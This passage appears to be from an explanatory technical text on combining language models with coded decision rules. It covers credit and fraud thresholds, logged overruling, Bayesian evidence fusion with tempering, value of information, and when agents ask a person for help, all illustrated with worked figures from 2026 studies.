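The explanation can also be wrong when the score is right. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave phi-2, a very small language model, the four factors that had most influenced a credit score and whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In a case they checked, the model wrote that three of the factors had raised the risk when they had lowered it. This shows that careful instructions don't rule out such errors, though one case with a weak model doesn't show how common they are. Pratama and Tseng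 recommend checking the text after it is written. Code can do this by comparing the direction and size of each stated factor with the decision record.

Stronger models make fewer of these errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. Some models made plausible but false statements about particular values in a person's data. These values were more common in some social groups than in others, so some groups received less accurate explanations. The differences disappeared with a more faithful model. Such errors can have legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision about them.

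### Thresholds that no longer fit

Code applies a wrong threshold as reliably as a right one. The appendicitis classifier shows how large the error can be. To compare its scores with actual outcomes, Bateni and Abdolali fitted a line for each hospital:

log-odds of appendicitis = a + b × log-odds of the score

For Regensburg, a is −2.94 and b is 1.11, so a score of 0.5, whose log-odds are zero, corresponds to a 5% chance of appendicitis. For Düsseldorf, a is −0.06 and b is 0.51, and the same score corresponds to a chance of nearly 50%. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 9.1% chance, which corresponds to a cut-off score of about 0.64 in Regensburg and 0.01 in Düsseldorf. These figures are rough because each line comes from at most 301 patients, but a cut-off of 0.64 would clearly miss many cases in Düsseldorf.

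The same can happen at one site when the base rate changes or a vendor updates the detector. Refitting the threshold on recent labelled cases fixes this, and decision records show when a refit is due. If the company records a 5% probability of fraud for 10,000 payments that it passes, about 500 should turn out to be fraudulent. A count of 900 would mean that the scores or the base rate are out of date. The company often never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so it may need to contact some of the affected customers or let a small random sample of these payments through.

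The original threshold may also have been a poor choice. Pratama and Tseng set theirs at 0.362 because this value maximised F1, a criterion they call economically arbitrary. They conclude that the choice of threshold affected the lender's costs more than the choice of model did.

### Limited, logged overruling

A fixed rule can't use a fact that isn't among its inputs. In the invented record, the customer has just reported the card stolen. The detector's inputs don't include that report, but a language model can read it in the customer's message. One way to use such information is to make the language model's judgment part of the score. In *JevRisk* (2026), code computes the warning signs of money laundering that regulators list. The decision model Jev then judges the whole case, including whether the activity is normal for the customer's occupation. The program turns Jev's answers into a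 risk score, which an operator can calibrate and test like any other.

For facts that nobody planned for, the operator can allow the language model to overrule the rule under a few conditions:

- The language model must cite a specific fact that the detector did not have. Without this condition, it could count the same evidence twice.
- It may make only certain changes. For example, it could send a payment to a person for review, but not release one that the rule would block.
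- Code logs the rule's action, the overruling and the reason, and alerts someone if the share of overruled decisions rises.

An operator who does allow releases can use the log to test whether they help. At the costs in the record, releases save money only if fewer than 9.1% of the released payments turn out to be fraudulent. The log would also show if a language model was usually wrong when it departed from the classifier, as Sharma's was.

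If many of the reasons in the log mention stolen cards, the company should add stolen-card reports to the detector's inputs, so that the rule takes them into account every time. If overrulings become more frequent without a common reason, the threshold or the detector may be out of date.

Letting the language model overrule the coded rule does little to correct extraction errors, because a model that has misread a message usually has no information that would reveal the mistake. A second model or the customer has to check the extracted values.

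## Combining several detectors and deciding when to gather more evidence

The decision rules described so far compare one probability with one threshold. Many systems run several tools on the same case, and an operator can often run another check before acting. These systems need a way to combine the results into a single probability and decide whether another check is worth running.

*Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller outside the language model to combine detector results and decide when to gather more evidence. The controller keeps a probability for the event of interest, such as fraud, and updates it each time a tool returns a result. It calls another tool only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The language models it calls don't need to follow Bayes' rule, because the controller treats their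 outputs as evidence.

### Two flags on one payment

For each report, the controller applies Bayes' rule in odds with an added exponent:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α

The exponent α is a reliability weight. The report counts in full at α = 1 and has less effect at smaller values. Statisticians call this reduction tempering.

Suppose two fraud detectors each flag 90% of fraudulent cases and 5% of legitimate ones, like the detector in the first example, so each flag multiplies the prior odds of 1/99 by 18. If the detectors make their errors independently, two flags give odds of 18 × 18 / 99 = 3.27, which is a probability of 76.6%. If the second detector is a copy of the first, its flag adds no evidence and the probability stays at 15.4%.

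In every 10,000 payments, the first detector flags 90 fraudulent and 495 legitimate ones. An independent second detector also flags 81 of those fraudulent payments but only about 25 of the legitimate ones. A copy of the first detector flags all 585 again, so it doesn't help separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

If both kinds of error cost the same, the controller should therefore block the payment if the detectors are independent and pass it if they are copies of each other. With the earlier costs of 100 and 1,000, the threshold is 9.1%, so the controller should block the payment in either case.

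### How much a correlated report is worth

Most pairs of detectors fall between these extremes, for example because their developers trained them on the same data. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a classic result for estimates with normally distributed errors of equal variance. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then k estimates are worth

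k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two estimates are worth 1.33, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. For yes-or-no flags, the formula is only a rough guide.

Asking several language models for a second opinion has the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the votes raised that number to three. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels whose errors are positively correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that combining such judges as if they were independent can produce overconfident results.

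Tempering is one remedy. If the controller counts the first flag in full and raises the second flag's likelihood ratio to the power 0.5, the probability of fraud is 43.5%. It reaches 50% at an exponent of 0.59. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the decision changes at 50%, so it depends on an exponent that the operator may know only roughly.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting each tool's exponent from its past accuracy or tuning it on cases with known outcomes. Past accuracy alone isn't enough, because two equally accurate detectors get the same exponent whether they are independent or identical. If both exponents are 0.5, two flags give a probability of 15.4%, which is right for identical detectors but far too low for independent ones. With the same exponents, a single flag gives only 4.1%, when it should give 15.4%.

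A more direct method is to recalibrate the combined result by collecting past payments that both detectors flagged and counting how many were fraudulent. If 85 of 285 were, the next payment that both detectors flag has about a 30% chance of being fraudulent, regardless of how the detectors' errors overlap. Ten detectors have 1,024 possible combinations of flags, too many to count separately, so the company would need to fit a statistical model to the labelled cases.

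### What another check is worth

Let L(p) be the expected cost of the better action at probability p, which is the smaller of (1 − p) × c_FP and p × c_FN. If a check can return several results z, each leading to a new probability p_z, its value is

value of information = L(p) − Σ P(z) × L(p_z)

The controller should buy the check if this value exceeds its price.

With costs of 100 and 1,000, blocking is the better action after one flag, at an expected cost of 84.6. The table shows the possible outcomes if the controller then consults an independent second detector.

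| Second detector | Chance of this result | New probability of fraud | Better action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the payment | 18.1% | 76.6% | Block | 23.4 |
| Doesn't flag it | 81.9% | 1.9% | Pass | 18.8 |

The average cost after the check is 19.6, so the check is worth up to 65. If the second detector is a copy of the first, the check is worth nothing, so a controller that wrongly assumed the two were independent could pay 60 for a result it already had.

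The check is also worthless if no result could change the action. If the first detector doesn't flag the payment, the probability of fraud is 0.1%, and a flag from the second would raise it only to 1.9%, well below the threshold. For the same reason, Vera Zúñiga's system for clinical scores requested only facts that could change the risk category. The value of information also depends on how likely the result is to change the action and how much that change would save.

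Considering only the next check can be a mistake. With a third independent detector, flags from both the second and third would raise that 0.1% to 25.6%, enough to justify blocking. The two checks together are worth about 0.6, even though the second alone is worth nothing. Calculating the value of every sequence of checks quickly becomes impractical, so Papamarkou and colleagues accept one-step calculations and learned approximations.

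### A test on coding agents

The position paper reports no experiments. It describes how a controller might manage code generation, diagnose a system failure and route requests between agents, and calls these examples "suggestive starting points". Its lead author and others then tested the code generation example in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), where six language models wrote or repaired programs on nine benchmarks.

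Here the uncertainty was about whether a program was correct. The controller could run a syntax check, run any public tests, or ask another language model to review the program. It could also request a new version, run the full test suite or give up. A correct program that passed the full tests earned 100 points, and each action deducted points.

Running the full tests every time was usually best when they cost less than about a tenth of the reward. When they cost between a tenth of the reward and the whole of it, the best policy was often to run the public tests first and the full tests only if the program passed. The Bayesian controllers did best when the full tests cost about as much as the reward or more.

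The controllers' largest gains were on SWE-Bench, a set of real software issues, where running the full tests deducted 90 points. They beat a policy of always running the tests by an average of 64 points per program. That policy lost about 62 points on average because the programs were correct only 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. Abandoning every program untested would have beaten it by almost as much. The controllers mostly avoided a test that deducted too many points, which was sensible under this scoring, but we can infer little from it about how well they combined evidence.

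On single-function coding tasks where running the full tests carried a 5-point penalty, the controller that planned several steps ahead scored between 2.6 points below and 4.0 points above a policy of always running them. The one-step controller scored up to 18.8 points below that policy.

The experiment also shows why a controller needs likelihood ratios measured for its own task. On one bug-fixing benchmark, the reviewing model approved correct programs at least 70 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. On another benchmark, it approved Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct programs about 10 percentage points less often than its incorrect ones.

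### When to ask for help

In many systems, the extra evidence comes from a person or a more capable model. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) defines the value of help as the probability that it would materially improve the agent's output. This differs from uncertainty, since an agent may be very unsure about a case where help wouldn't improve its output.

The operator sets a limit on missed help, for example that the agent may act alone in at most 10% of the cases where help would have improved the output. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the policy with the fewest requests asks for help whenever the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold. Every request counts equally, so the agent should start with the cases where help is most likely to matter. If the operator knows the penalties for a request and for a missed improvement,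 they determine the threshold. When a request has a penalty of 5 and a missed improvement has a penalty of 50, the agent should ask if help has more than a 10% chance of improving the output.

Kiyani and colleagues tested three older models on four tasks. The table shows some results from when the models decided for themselves whether to ask. The last column gives the share of useful help a model would have missed if it had asked equally often but at random.

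| Model and task | Help would have improved the answer | Model asked | Useful help missed | Missed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, medical diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions about tables | 24.0% | 76.4% | 10.8% | 23.6% |

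In three of the 12 combinations of model and task, including two in the table, the model's requests were no better targeted than random ones.

Kiyani and colleagues' alternative uses a small model outside the agent to estimate the value of help. The method requests help when the estimate reaches a threshold. It also does so in a random fraction of the other cases, often 10%, because asking is the only way to find out whether help would have mattered. The threshold falls when help proves useful in a case below it, and rises slightly when help proves useful in a case above it. When the target was set to the share of useful help that the agent itself had missed, the method made fewer requests in all 12 combinations with estimates learned from the text of the task.

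The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of cases but is weak for short runs. With typical settings from the experiments and 95% confidence, the missed share could exceed the target by up to 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered, and by up to 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the missed share settled near the target in all 12 combinations.

The framework also treats a request for help as merely wasted, not harmful, when the help turns a right answer into a wrong one. Extra clinical information corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses, but overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the information must have turned about 11% of the diagnoses from right to wrong.

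### A cascade that learns from human answers

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a system with three levels. A small model, Llama 1B, answers first. If its estimated chance of being right is too low, Llama 8B answers instead. If either model's estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to a person. The person's answer then becomes training data for adjusting the thresholds, with the aim of minimising

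P(wrong answer given) + λ_c × computing cost + λ_a × P(asking a person)

Fanconi and van der Schaar set λ_a to 0.1, which makes asking a person a tenth as bad as giving a wrong answer. If we ignore the penalty for computation, the system should therefore ask a person whenever an answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But it decides whether to ask based on the spread of the estimated chance, not the estimate itself. If an answer from Llama 8B has an estimated 60% chance of being right and the spread is small enough, the system gives that answer.

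Across 1,000 simulated questions per dataset, the cascade had a lower total loss than either model with a human fallback on two sets of school science questions and one set of medical questions. It showed no clear gain on the other medical set, MedQA, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

The system gets feedback only on questions it sends to a person, so its confident mistakes go undetected. Kiyani and colleagues address this by requesting feedback at random. A fraud team could similarly review a small random sample of apparently safe payments.

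### When the controller's model is wrong

Papamarkou and colleagues concede that the controller's probability is only as good as its model of the tools. Free text from a language model is especially hard to turn into a likelihood ratio, and an accurate ratio can become outdated. Suppose both detectors still catch 90% of fraud, but a change in customers' habits doubles their false-positive rates from 5% to 10%. The likelihood ratio of each flag falls from 18 to 9, and two independent flags now mean a 45% probability of fraud. A controller still using 18 would calculate 76.6% and, at equal error costs, block a payment it should allow. Each additional flag from a detector with the same fault would double the error in the odds again.

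An agent's stated confidence is not dependable. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The position paper recommends recalibrating on measured outcomes, tempering the updates and handing the case to a person when the probability is fragile.

### Prompting, learned policies and robust control

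The simplest alternative is to give a language model the evidence and costs and let it decide. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that this works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that the lack of an explicit probability holds it back. They expect a controller to matter more with longer tasks, higher stakes and more tools.

Frontier models can combine correlated evidence very well when the prompt describes the correlation. In November 2026, Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt described how reports from the same source were related. Some prompts also told the model to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting.

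When the reports were independent, that instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate. They followed it in all 744 cases, and their average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044. The rule's own error is also 0.044, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. The instruction also hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when reports were independent, but helped it when they were copies. An operator who adds such an instruction without measuring the correlation between reports could easily make a good model less accurate.

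Deciding when to stop gathering evidence seems harder for language models. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that even the small model Qwen3-8B can follow the best policy in an artificial search problem if the prompt includes the probabilities. But in Chu and Huang's scenarios, which also gave every probability and cost, several models bought too many tests. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents often keep searching after judging their results useless, and that including the stopping rule in the prompt only partly fixes this. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) finds that many models ask uninformative questions in a game based on Battleship, and that methods for choosing better questions help.

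Another option is to train the policy. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a model that pays to inspect up to 14 candidates and then chooses one. Before training, the model inspected all 14 at a cost of 134 and ended with a net loss of 40.71. After training, it stopped after eight, paid 27 and chose the same candidate for a net gain of 66.29. *CaRT* (2025) trains models to stop asking questions once they have enough information, including in medical diagnosis. A trained policy doesn't need explicit likelihood ratios, but if it was trained with fixed costs, it may need retraining when they change, whereas a controller written in code needs only the updated costs.

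Robust control chooses the action with the least bad worst plausible case, so it doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose both detectors flag a payment, each kind of error costs 1,000, and the operator knows only that the detectors are somewhere between exact copies of each other and fully independent. The probability of fraud is then between 15.4% and 76.6%. Passing the payment has an expected cost of at most 766, while blocking it could have an expected cost of up to 846, so the robust choice is to pass. The operator doesn't have to guess the correlation, but this choice may be too cautious if the worst case is unlikely.

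These approaches can also be combined. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a small trained estimator reads a language model's internal activity to decide which questions most need a tool. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a controller in code acts whenever the state of the task determines the next step, and can call a language model otherwise. When data are scarce, the controller can start with a language model's probability estimates and correct them as cases accumulate. For example, a guess that a detector flags 5% of legitimate payments might be given the same weight as 20 past payments, one of them flagged. If the detector then flags 27 of the next 180 legitimate payments, the estimate rises to (1 + 27) / 200 = 14%.
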